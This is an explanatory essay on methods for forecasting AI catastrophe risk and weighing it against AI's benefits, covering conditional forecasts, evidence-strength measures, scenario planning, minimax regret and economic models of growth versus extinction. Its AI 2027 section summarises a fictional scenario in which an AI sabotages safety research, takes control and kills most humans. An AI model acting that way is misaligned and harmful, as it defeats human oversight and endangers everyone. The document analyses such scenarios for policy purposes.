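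AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Institute tested them about a year before Alexander's post. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a government about a law's effect. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very dangerous or only slightly dangerous, and a strict law would halve the risk in either case. Governments are more likely to pass the law if they see signs of danger.

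| | Very dangerous | Slightly dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the law | 20% | 2% |
| Risk with the law | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% |

If the law passes, AI is probably very dangerous, and the risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%. If it doesn't pass, the risk is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%. Both forecasts are correct, but a minister who compared them would conclude that the law increases the risk, when it actually halves the risk whether or not AI is very dangerous.

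She could avoid this by asking for separate forecasts for very dangerous and slightly dangerous AI. Real decisions involve many more such factors, and ten yes-or-no factors would require forecasts for 1,024 combinations. No human panel would make that many, but an AI could do it fairly cheaply. The Institute is testing whether the AI's forecasts would be any good using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. Success in a game with fixed rules would be encouraging, but it might not carry over to superintelligence, where nobody knows the rules.

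One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that AI risk has no obvious baseline. For an asteroid, we can define the risk if nobody does anything and then ask how much a deflection mission would reduce it. With AI, companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of making a product that people will buy. But a government can compare two specific laws without imagining a world with no safety work, as long as it tells the forecasters exactly what each law would require, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are entirely useless here.

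## What can be published when no single probability can be defended?

A forecaster who can't defend 1% over 10% as the probability of an AI catastrophe can still publish how strong the evidence is on each side. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

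Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know of only one star among the six sides, so the evidence in favour of a star is 1/6, which he calls the Belief. Only two sides are definitely blank, so up to four could have stars, and the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. You might instead say that the probability of a star is 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have one.

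You would also say 1/3 if you had seen all six sides and two of them had stars. The single number doesn't show which case you are in, and that matters to anyone who could pay to look at another side.

### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

Lohn divides an expert's view into three shares that add up to one: evidence for the catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is the first share, and Plausibility is one minus the second.

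He applies this to the 2023 adversarial collaboration, in which the concerned group initially put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Those numbers could reflect very different states of knowledge.

| Possible expert | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, knows a lot | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
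| Concerned, knows little | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |
| Sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |

The experts in the last two rows agree about the evidence for a catastrophe, although their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. They disagree only about the evidence against it, so more arguments about how AI might kill people would not help resolve their disagreement. Nobody asked the real participants these questions, but their written reasons suggest that they disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe as well as the evidence against it.

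Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the evidence for an outcome by the total evidence for and against it, which leaves out ignorance. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two sides would give the die a 42% chance of a star rather than 33%, and would put the concerned expert who knows little at about 50%. Because the probability depends on how ignorance is treated, it is safer to ask experts directly for their shares of evidence for, evidence against and ignorance than to work them out from a probability.

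Plausibility is also easy to misuse. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and motivate more aggressive policy. But for the concerned expert who knows little, a catastrophe has a Plausibility of 99.85% and its absence has one of 99.95%. Both numbers are high because she knows almost nothing, so the high Plausibility of a catastrophe is not by itself a reason to act.

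### Combining evidence that conflicts

A murder trial with two witnesses illustrates how these shares combine. Mrs. Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard, and Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If only one person did it, the witnesses can't both be right.

| Who is reliable | Calculation | Share | Points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Peacock | 0.8 × 0.25 | 20% | Mustard |
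| Only Scarlett | 0.2 × 0.75 | 15% | Plum |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.25 | 5% | Nobody |
| Both | 0.8 × 0.75 | 60% | Impossible |

Dempster's rule discards the impossible 60% and scales up the rest, which gives 50% for Mustard, 37.5% for Plum and 12.5% for ignorance. Yager's rule instead adds the 60% to ignorance and leaves Mustard at 20%. A juror who doubts the witnesses because they conflict so much should prefer Yager's rule.

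Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of an AI catastrophe. The combined result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% represent. If they represent ignorance, each expert adds some evidence for a catastrophe and none against, so the combined Belief rises to 32%. If they represent evidence against a catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, which is lower than either expert's figure because two independent experts both have strong evidence that it won't happen. In this second case, Yager's rule gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

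Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. Most AI experts have read the same arguments, so a compromise between their readings usually makes more sense. Lohn suggests using logarithmic pooling, which is related to the geometric mean, to find one. It gives about 17% for these two experts if neither has any ignorance.

Lohn admits that the rules can have paradoxical results. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh found a well-known example, adapted here to AI. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that any catastrophe would come from deliberate misuse and gives 1% to an accident. Another is 99% sure that it would come from AI escaping control and also gives 1% to an accident. Dempster's rule gives an accident 100%, because it is the only cause that both experts consider possible.

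Lohn also lists other tools, including probability boxes and fuzzy sets. A probability box gives upper and lower limits on the chance of exceeding each level of harm. An analyst might give a 30–50% chance of an AI accident that costs at least $1 billion and a 1–20% chance of one that costs at least $100 billion, which would show readers that she knows much less about the larger one. A fuzzy set allows an event to count partly as a catastrophe. If the threshold is a million deaths, an epidemic that kills 990,000 could count as 0.99 of a catastrophe instead of zero. This is a sensible way to think about harm, but it works badly in a forecast because whoever scores the forecast has to decide whether the event happened.

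None of this makes experts better informed. Lohn says policymakers should be as sceptical of an expert's opinion of how strong the evidence is as they are of her probability, and that analysts have had more practice giving probabilities than judging the strength of evidence. The two extra questions are still worth asking because they add almost no work and the answers can show what people disagree about.

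### When the range is too wide

An analyst can also publish a lower and an upper probability. The lower is the most she would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and the upper is the least she would sell one for. For a star on the half-seen die, she would buy at 17 cents or less, sell at 67 cents or more, and do neither at prices in between.

Belief and Plausibility often work as these two limits, though Lohn warns that they may not once someone has combined conflicting sources.

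A wide range can be enough for a decision. The $50 billion safety measure from the previous section is worth its cost if the risk of a $100 trillion disaster is above 0.1%. A minister who is told that the risk is between 0.5% and 8% should therefore approve it, even though the top of the range is 16 times the bottom. A range of 0.02% to 8% wouldn't settle the matter. She could act on the upper figure out of caution, but then she should also approve a version that costs $1 trillion, which is worth it only if the risk is above 2%. A colleague with the same information who acts on the lower figure would reject both, and the two would disagree only because of their attitudes to uncertainty.

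She could instead buy a cheaper measure that makes sense even at 0.02%, or pay for research that might move one end of the range past 0.1%. Narrowing the range from 0.02–8% to 0.02–4% would be scientific progress, but it wouldn't help her decide, because both ranges include 0.1%.

The ends of a range need defending too. An expert who can't explain why she says 5% and not 2% may find it just as hard to explain why her lower limit is 0.02% and not 0.2%, and in this example the lower limit is the number that matters.

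### Building scenarios

Scenario planning describes the different futures that a policy might have to work in, whereas a range shows only how uncertain an analyst is about one event. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* describes it as a group of methods for evaluating strategies across several plausible futures, and recommends it for AI governance because neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods yield reliable predictions there.

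Suppose a government wants to protect hospitals from criminals who use AI to hack them. It starts by choosing the uncertainties that matter most and are hardest to predict. An ageing population will affect hospitals, but it is fairly predictable, so it belongs in every scenario. The government chooses two uncertainties, which are whether AI gets better at hacking quickly or slowly, and whether a few companies keep control of the best models or anyone can download them. Combining these outcomes gives four scenarios.

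It then tests its policies in each one. Say it is considering a rule that AI companies must check who their customers are, and a five-year programme to replace hospitals' old software.

| | A few companies control the best models | Anyone can download the best models |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Checks work, new software arrives in time | Checks fail, new software arrives in time |
| **Fast progress** | Checks work, new software arrives too late | Checks fail, new software arrives too late |

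Both policies fail in the last future, so the government needs another measure for that future, such as training hospitals to work for a week without computers. It could have missed this need if it had planned only for the most likely future.

Last, it names signs that would show which future is arriving. These could include how many months the best downloadable model lags behind the best private one, and how soon criminals begin to use a software flaw after it is discovered. If the lag shrinks from a year to two months, the government should stop relying on customer checks. The government should set that trigger in advance, because an official who has spent years on the checks will be tempted to explain the change away.

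Public bodies have published AI scenarios of this kind, usually without probabilities. The UK Government Office for Science produced five for 2030, including one in which AI disappoints. The OECD's scenarios and the International AI Safety Report 2026 both treat slower, steady and faster progress up to 2030 as plausible. *The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The think tank chose them partly because they were varied and thought-provoking, so giving each a 20% chance would be a mistake.

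Climate researchers have the best reason for leaving out probabilities. Their pathways describe how population, technology and policy could lead to higher or lower emissions, and their readers help decide which one the world follows. It is odd to tell a government that there is a 30% chance of strict climate policy when it is about to vote on that policy. This argument is weaker for questions that no government can decide, such as how hard it is to control a superintelligent AI.

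### AI 2027, a forecast in the form of a story

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is far more detailed. It tells a single story almost month by month until the story splits into two endings. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains the project in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain nearly automates computer programming in early 2027, and China steals its model. The company's AI then speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence arrives within about a year. After signs emerge that the AI is sabotaging safety research, a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, and by 2030 the AI controls nearly everything and kills almost all humans with a biological weapon. In the other they slow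 down by a few months, switch to a safer design, and people survive.

The authors thought the race ending more likely. They added the second ending partly to show what success might look like and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were. They also tried to write a happy ending in which making AI safe took more than a few months, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because it would have required a much longer slowdown than they thought international rivalry would allow.

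Failure to write a plausible scenario for a policy may be the most useful result of the exercise. A plan to "pause until AI is safe" can sound fine until someone has to write down what China does in the fourth month. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* makes this a general test by requiring a policy's supporters to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. The test is useful, although a good writer can probably make a bad policy look plausible.

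### Why added detail is convincing

Each detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true, just as each step added to Carlsmith's chain lowers the overall probability. Yet people often find the more detailed story more believable, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction effect.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the classic experiments in 1983. They told people about Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student. About 85% of one group thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Critics reply that people may take "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. The question format also matters. In a similar problem about heart attacks, 65% made the mistake when Tversky and Kahneman asked for percentages, but only 25% did when they asked how many people out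 of 100.

Another of their experiments is closer to AI forecasting and harder to dismiss. In 1982 they questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though an invasion was only one way the break could come about. Each analyst saw only one version, so nobody could have misread one by comparing it with the other.

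*AI 2027* is subject to this effect, and its appeal partly depends on it. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. Scott Alexander, a skilled writer, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, which surely made the story more persuasive but not more probable.

Lifland accepts that many of the details are unlikely. He recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20% to the goals that the story's AI ends up with. He argues that any specific guess about those goals would be improbable, and that whatever happens will also include many improbable details. He and his co-authors tried to choose the most likely course for the main points, such as whether AI develops its own goals and how far governments get involved, and then filled in the rest.

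He adds that a writer who picks the most likely event at every step will describe a world that is too calm. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of an extraordinary event. The most likely outcome for any month is that none occurs, so the story would never include one. But the chance of at least one in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

This is a good defence of writing detailed scenarios, but readers can't easily tell which sentences are the authors' main claims and which are there to add detail. The authors publish numerical forecasts beside the story and in its appendices. They could also mark the few claims they stand behind and give a probability for each, so that a reader who doubts the biological weapon knows how little depends on it.

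### How well AI 2027 has held up

Because the story is so detailed, people can check it against what happens. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) did this and estimated how fast reality was moving relative to the story. At 75% of the story's pace, for example, an event set 12 months after the start would happen after 16 months.

| Graded in | Result | Based on |
|---|---|---|
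| February 2026 | About 65% of the story's pace | Numerical predictions for 2025 |
| August 2026 | 70–90%, or roughly 75% | An updated set of predictions |
| November 2026 | Five months ahead | How much AI is speeding up AI progress |

In February, OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion predicted in the story. Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, was slower than predicted, with a best score of 74.5% by mid-2025 rather than 85%. The overall result also depended on the method of averaging. The mean of all 15 predictions was 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the forecasters averaged by category and got about 65%. They explained this choice, which made their record look worse.

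The August figures come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The rise from 65% to 75% may not mean that progress sped up, because the authors dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. The update also reports some clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as far as the authors knew, and a survey they used to track public attention to AI showed no increase. They called public attention their biggest error, but wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure.

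In November, Lifland and his colleagues changed their forecasts sharply after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and his colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level that the story reaches five months later. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance.

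The November result measures only one thing, so it doesn't replace the 75%. The evidence behind it is also hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR also says much of that material had several plausible interpretations.

*AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside grader, counted 27 of 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track in April 2026. It classed four as behind and the other 22 as "emerging" or not yet testable. Leaving out those 22 raises the share to 87%, so admirers and critics of the story can each cite a figure that supports their view.

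None of these grades covers the part of the story that frightens people, and correct predictions about revenue and programming are little evidence that this part is correct too.

### Policies that do acceptably in many futures

A government can also compare its policies across futures without deciding which future is most likely. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for this called robust decision making. Analysts use a computer model to test a policy in thousands of futures, look for the combinations of conditions in which it fails, change the policy to deal with them, and test it again. The goal is a policy that does acceptably in most futures, even if it is not the best policy in any of them.

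*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* suggests that models of broad AI policies are worth building because many organisations can use the same model, and that language models will make the software cheaper. A cheap model could still leave out the failure that matters, since it can only explore futures that follow from what its builders put in.

Minimax regret is one rule for choosing a robust policy. A policy's regret in a scenario is how much less it achieves than the best policy for that scenario. The rule picks the policy whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest. Here are three policies and three scenarios, with invented net benefits in billions of dollars.

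| Policy | AI stalls | Steady progress | Dangerous progress | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 50 | 100 | −400 | 50 |
| Compulsory safety tests | 30 | 70 | −80 | 42.5 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected values are based on assumed probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5% for the scenarios. The expected value of no new rules is 0.5 × 50 + 0.45 × 100 − 0.05 × 400 = 50, the highest of the three expected values.

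The best results in the three scenarios are 50, 100 and 0. Subtracting each policy's result from these gives the regrets.

| Policy | AI stalls | Steady progress | Dangerous progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Compulsory safety tests | 20 | 30 | 80 | 80 |
| Pause | 50 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The safety tests are the best option under minimax regret, although having no new rules is best under expected value. Someone who trusts the 5% figure should follow expected value, but anyone who thinks it could easily be 15% has a good reason to prefer the tests.

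But the tests would be the minimax regret choice even if dangerous progress had a chance of one in a billion. Adding a scenario that hardly anyone believes in can also change the result. If analysts added an enormous boom, in which no new rules brought 1,000, the tests 500 and a pause nothing, the largest regrets would become 400 for no new rules, 500 for the tests and 1,000 for a pause. The choice would then be no new rules. A lobbyist could get the result he wanted by persuading the analysts to include another scenario.

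### What goes wrong without weights

The strongest reason not to give up probabilities altogether is that people can use unweighted scenarios to support whatever they already favour. A minister who dislikes regulation can plan for the scenario in which AI stalls, and a campaigner can quote the one in which it kills everybody, both citing the same official report.

Climate researchers have argued for decades about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. In 2001 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider complained in *Nature* that a major set of emissions scenarios had none, leaving readers to guess their own. Two of the scientists behind the scenarios, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, replied that nobody can calculate the probability of future human choices the way physicists calculate natural frequencies. Schneider's worry turned out to be justified, because many studies and news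 reports later presented a very high-emissions pathway as "business as usual", although its designers had meant it as an extreme case.

Rough weights would prevent much of this, and readers need them anyway to combine LEAP's risks for slow and rapid progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at "under 50%", though not far under. He worries that others now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. He also says that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when AI takes longer. His advice is close to robust decision making, but it still depends on a weight, because preparing for 2027 would be a waste of effort if he thought such an AI had a one-in-a-million chance of arriving that year.

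An analyst who can't defend even a rough weight can publish the probabilities at which the best decision changes. In the example with three policies, if the first two scenarios keep their relative odds, the safety tests have the highest expected value when the chance of dangerous progress is between about 7% and 38%. People who put that chance at 10% and 30% should therefore both support the tests. Someone who puts it at 5% shouldn't, and disagrees with them about whether the chance is above about 7%.

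## How are AI's benefits estimated and weighed against the risks?

The example of the three policies used invented benefits. To compare real policies, a government needs forecasts of AI's benefits as well as its harms. LEAP, the expert panel that forecast AI catastrophes in May and June 2026, forecast the benefits a few weeks later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports what the panel's members expect under slow and under rapid AI progress up to 2030.

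### What the experts expect AI to improve

About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. The median expert expects 1.65 million such deaths in 2050 with slow progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. Many panellists doubted that drugs discovered by AI would make much difference soon, because weak health systems and poverty keep the death toll high. Several thought AI might help by reducing poverty.

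The median forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 is 85 years if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid, compared with 79 now. Many forecasters expected the gains to differ by income. Others pointed out that people in Monaco and San Marino already live longer than Americans, so the US could gain years just by catching up.

Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects them to grow by 5% in 2050 and sees a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. The forecast for emerging and developing economies is close to 6%, compared with 4.4% in 2025, so their growth would rise by less. Some panellists feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and deprive poorer ones of the usual route out of poverty.

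GDP includes little of the value of free chatbots, so the Institute also asked for forecasts of how much money American users would want for giving up chatbots for a month. The median forecast for the average user was about $450 in 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if AI progress is rapid. A few heavy users raise this average, so most people would probably accept much less.

The panel expected almost no change in people's satisfaction with their lives. On a scale from 0 to 10, the world average was 5.44 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 are 5.5 to 5.6, whatever happens with AI. Panellists noted that the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic barely moved the average. People may get used to almost anything. The scale may also be poor at detecting large changes in people's lives, in which case a flat forecast is weak evidence that AI won't improve them.

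### Why growth forecasts disagree

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several forecasts of how much AI will add to the economy. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates of the total gain over ten years average about 1.25%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. Ten years of growth at 30% would make the economy almost 14 times as large.

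Acemoglu estimates that AI will be able to do about 5% of all work profitably within ten years and will cut the cost of that work by about 14%, which raises productivity by 0.05 × 14% = 0.7%. Extra investment brings the effect on output to a little over 1%. People who expect explosive growth think AI will also do research, including research on better AI, so that each improvement speeds up the next. Acemoglu's calculation leaves this out because it is based on existing tasks.

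The usual reply is that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI did half the work of building a house instantly but the rest, such as bricklaying, took as long as ever, builders could finish at most twice as many houses a year, however capable the AI became. So the two sides disagree mostly about how much work AI will be unable to do, and neither Acemoglu's 5% nor Aschenbrenner's 30% resolves this disagreement.

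Between October 2025 and February 2026, Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and his colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Swedroe's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the experts' median forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year, close to the historical trend. Son Dakika's *Yapay Zekanın Ekonomik Etkileri* reports that, assuming rapid AI progress, the forecast rose to 3.3% for 2030 and 3.5% for 2050. In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, Klement, an investor, interprets the survey as showing that only AI industry insiders expected growth above 4% even with rapid progress. He suspects them of promoting their own business, though they may also know more about what is coming.

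Comparing the 2.5% with LEAP's 5% exaggerates the disagreement, because the 2.5% allows for every speed of AI progress and the 5% assumes rapid progress. Comparing 3.5% with 5% is fairer. LEAP also asked about all advanced economies and includes AI scientists and industry leaders among its experts, which could explain some of the remaining gap.

Other forecasts of benefits are too vague to compare. In a Financial Times survey of 94 economists, 54% said that many or nearly all G20 countries would see significant gains from AI in the next decade, according to Búsqueda's *La economía mundial se encamina a un auge impulsado por IA*. An economist who expects an extra 0.2% a year and one who expects an extra 3% could both have agreed with that statement.

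### Do the expected deaths outweigh the lives saved?

LEAP's forecasts of disease and catastrophe both involve deaths, so it is tempting to subtract one from the other. Rapid progress raises the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 from 1% to 5%, and the catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of some eight billion people. The extra expected deaths are therefore at least

0.04 × 800 million = 32 million.

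For the benefit, suppose the number of deaths that rapid progress prevents grows evenly from zero in 2030 to 1.15 million a year in 2050. The total is

½ × 20 × 1.15 million = 11.5 million.

On these figures, rapid progress causes nearly three deaths for each life it saves. But a few changes to the assumptions can make this ratio much worse or reverse it.

| Version | Extra expected deaths | Deaths prevented |
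|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 32 million | 11.5 million |
| One in five catastrophes kills everyone, the rest a tenth | 90 million | 11.5 million |
| Rapid progress also prevents 5% of all other deaths by 2050 | 32 million | 41.5 million |
| Both sides continue to 2100 | 64 million | 69 million |

The third row matters because the three diseases cause only about 4% of the roughly 60 million deaths worldwide each year. If rapid progress also prevented a share of the other deaths that rose steadily from zero to about 3.5% by 2050, the two sides would be equal. The panel's forecast for American life expectancy suggests its members expect AI to help with much more than malaria.

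In the last row, the gap in catastrophe risk grows to eight percentage points, but prevented deaths also accumulate for another 50 years. This assumes that rapid progress keeps preventing 1.15 million deaths a year after 2050. That number is probably too high, since these diseases would also keep declining if AI progress were slow.

Expected deaths should also be based on averages, but LEAP's figures are medians. Suppose three equally credible experts put the risk at 0.5%, 1% and 1.5% with slow progress, and at 1%, 5% and 30% with rapid progress. The medians differ by four percentage points, as LEAP's do, but the averages are 1% and 12%, a difference of 11 points. Rapid progress would then add at least 88 million expected deaths. The median of 500,000 disease deaths has a similar problem, because it doesn't show how likely the experts think it is that the diseases disappear or that nothing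 improves.

The expert who gives the middle estimate for catastrophe may be far from the middle on disease, so the calculation might not represent anyone's opinion. The Institute could avoid this by calculating the balance separately for each panellist who answered both surveys, then publishing the spread of results.

Even a perfect count of deaths would not show how many years of life were lost. Malaria kills mostly young children, so preventing one of those deaths may save 60 years of life, while the average person alive today has about 40 years left. The calculation also ignores wealth and freedom. The same experts saw a roughly 25% chance that rapid progress would leave two of today's eight largest democracies authoritarian by 2040, and there is no accepted way to weigh that harm against the benefit of preventing diseases such as tuberculosis.

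### How much risk is growth worth?

Economists often compare deaths with money by asking how much income people would give up for a longer life. Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses this approach to weigh faster growth against extinction. In his first model, a society chooses how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year of use makes people about 10% richer and has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Another year is worth the risk as long as

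value of a year of life / yearly consumption ≤ growth rate / yearly risk.

The right-hand side is 10% / 1% = 10. For the left-hand side, Jones starts with a typical American estimate that the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is worth $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so the ratio is about 6. This is below 10, so the society should run the AI for now. As people get richer, though, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the left-hand side rises. The society should stop running the AI when that side reaches 10.

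How long people would choose to run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People would then run the AI for 40 years and become 55 times as rich, at a 33% risk of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before, so well-being can't exceed a certain maximum however rich people become. They would then stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having taken a 4% risk of extinction.

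Doubling the yearly risk to 2% lowers the right-hand side to 5, which is already less than 6, so they should never start. Jones says he made up both the 1% and the 2%. An uncertainty that most forecasters would consider small can therefore change the answer from 40 years of AI to none.

A one-step version is easier to check. Call people's well-being today *u*₀ and their well-being after a successful launch *u*₁, and count death as zero. An extinction risk of *p* is worth taking if

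(1 − *p*) × *u*₁ > *u*₀.

The break-even risk is therefore 1 − *u*₀/*u*₁. Let *c* be consumption, with today's level equal to 1. Jones's ratio of 6 then makes well-being today equal to 6 under both assumptions and fixes the constants in the formulas below. Now suppose AI makes everyone ten times as rich.

| Assumption | Well-being | Today | After | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log utility | 6 + ln *c* | 6 | 8.30 | 27.7% |
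| Risk aversion of 2 | 7 − 1/*c* | 6 | 6.90 | 13.0% |

In the second row, even infinite wealth would raise well-being only to 7 and the break-even risk to 14.3%. That is just 1.3 percentage points more risk than becoming ten times as rich would justify.

The one-step version is also too favourable to AI, because it assumes that people who reject the gamble never get any richer. In Jones's second model, the economy grows at 2% a year without AI, and the break-even risk for infinite wealth falls to 7.1%.

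Someone who believes LEAP's forecast of life satisfaction might accept even less risk. If the average rises from 5.44 to 5.6 and we measure well-being by it, the break-even risk is 2.9%. This is a rough illustration, since it treats a score of zero as equivalent to death, and many people with a low score would still much rather be alive.

### Longer lives and future generations

The answer changes a lot if AI also helps people live longer. In Jones's second model, AI poses a one-time extinction risk at launch. If the launch succeeds, growth rises to 10% a year, and the yearly death rate may also fall from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

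| Risk aversion | Break-even risk, growth only | Break-even risk, growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 (log utility) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Each gain in wealth adds less to a person's life than the one before, but in this model a second century of life is as good as the first. Longer lives can therefore make up for a risk of death much more easily than wealth can. However, the results depend on medicine adding about a hundred years to people's lives, while LEAP's median expert expects rapid progress to add ten years to American life expectancy by 2100.

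Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the break-even risk. In the version of Jones's model with infinite wealth and a risk aversion of 2, discounting the future less lowers the break-even risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because extinction would destroy more of what people value. If AI does lengthen lives, the break-even risk rises from 30% to 91%.

The 91% is somewhat suspect because, in the model, a lower death rate also makes the population grow faster forever. With the rates Jones chose, the future with AI counts about 11 times as much as the future without it, which gives the 91% (1 − 1/11). In another of his examples, where the population doesn't keep growing, a risk of up to 50% would be worth taking if everyone lived twice as long and the future counted fully.

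That is still a gamble with the survival of humanity, and many people would refuse it. The break-even figures are this high partly because the model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and counting it as worse would lower all the figures.

### Paying to reduce the risk

A society can also run the AI and spend money to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much it should spend. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than US GDP per person (about $85,000).

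His model accounts for how effective the spending is, since not every dollar would reduce the risk. In the main version, the risk is 1% over ten years, at most half of it is avoidable through safety work, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, or 1.58 years of GDP in total. This removes about two-thirds of the avoidable risk and leaves a total risk of 0.67%.

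Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending on reducing AI risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Each run calculates the best spending for someone who already knows how dangerous AI is and how well safety research works. A real government has to choose before it knows either, so the average is not quite a recommendation.

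The least certain number is how much each dollar spent on safety reduces the risk. Nobody has tried spending a tenth of GDP on AI safety, and there may not be enough good researchers or projects to use the money. Jones's argument is more convincing for moderate sums. Spending at least 1% of GDP was best in 65% of the runs, even though the model gave no weight to future generations.

Shulman and Thornley similarly argue, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes in general. They object that appeals to all future generations would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which a democratic government can't demand.

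### Waiting instead of giving up

Jones's earlier model omits the option of waiting for AI to become safer, as he notes. Tom Houlden's extension, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the option of a pause. A coding error affected Houlden's original results on pausing, and the corrected results support a pause under some assumptions.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, looks at waiting in more detail. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching at an extinction risk of *x* increases expected lifespan if

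(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below about 97% is worth taking.

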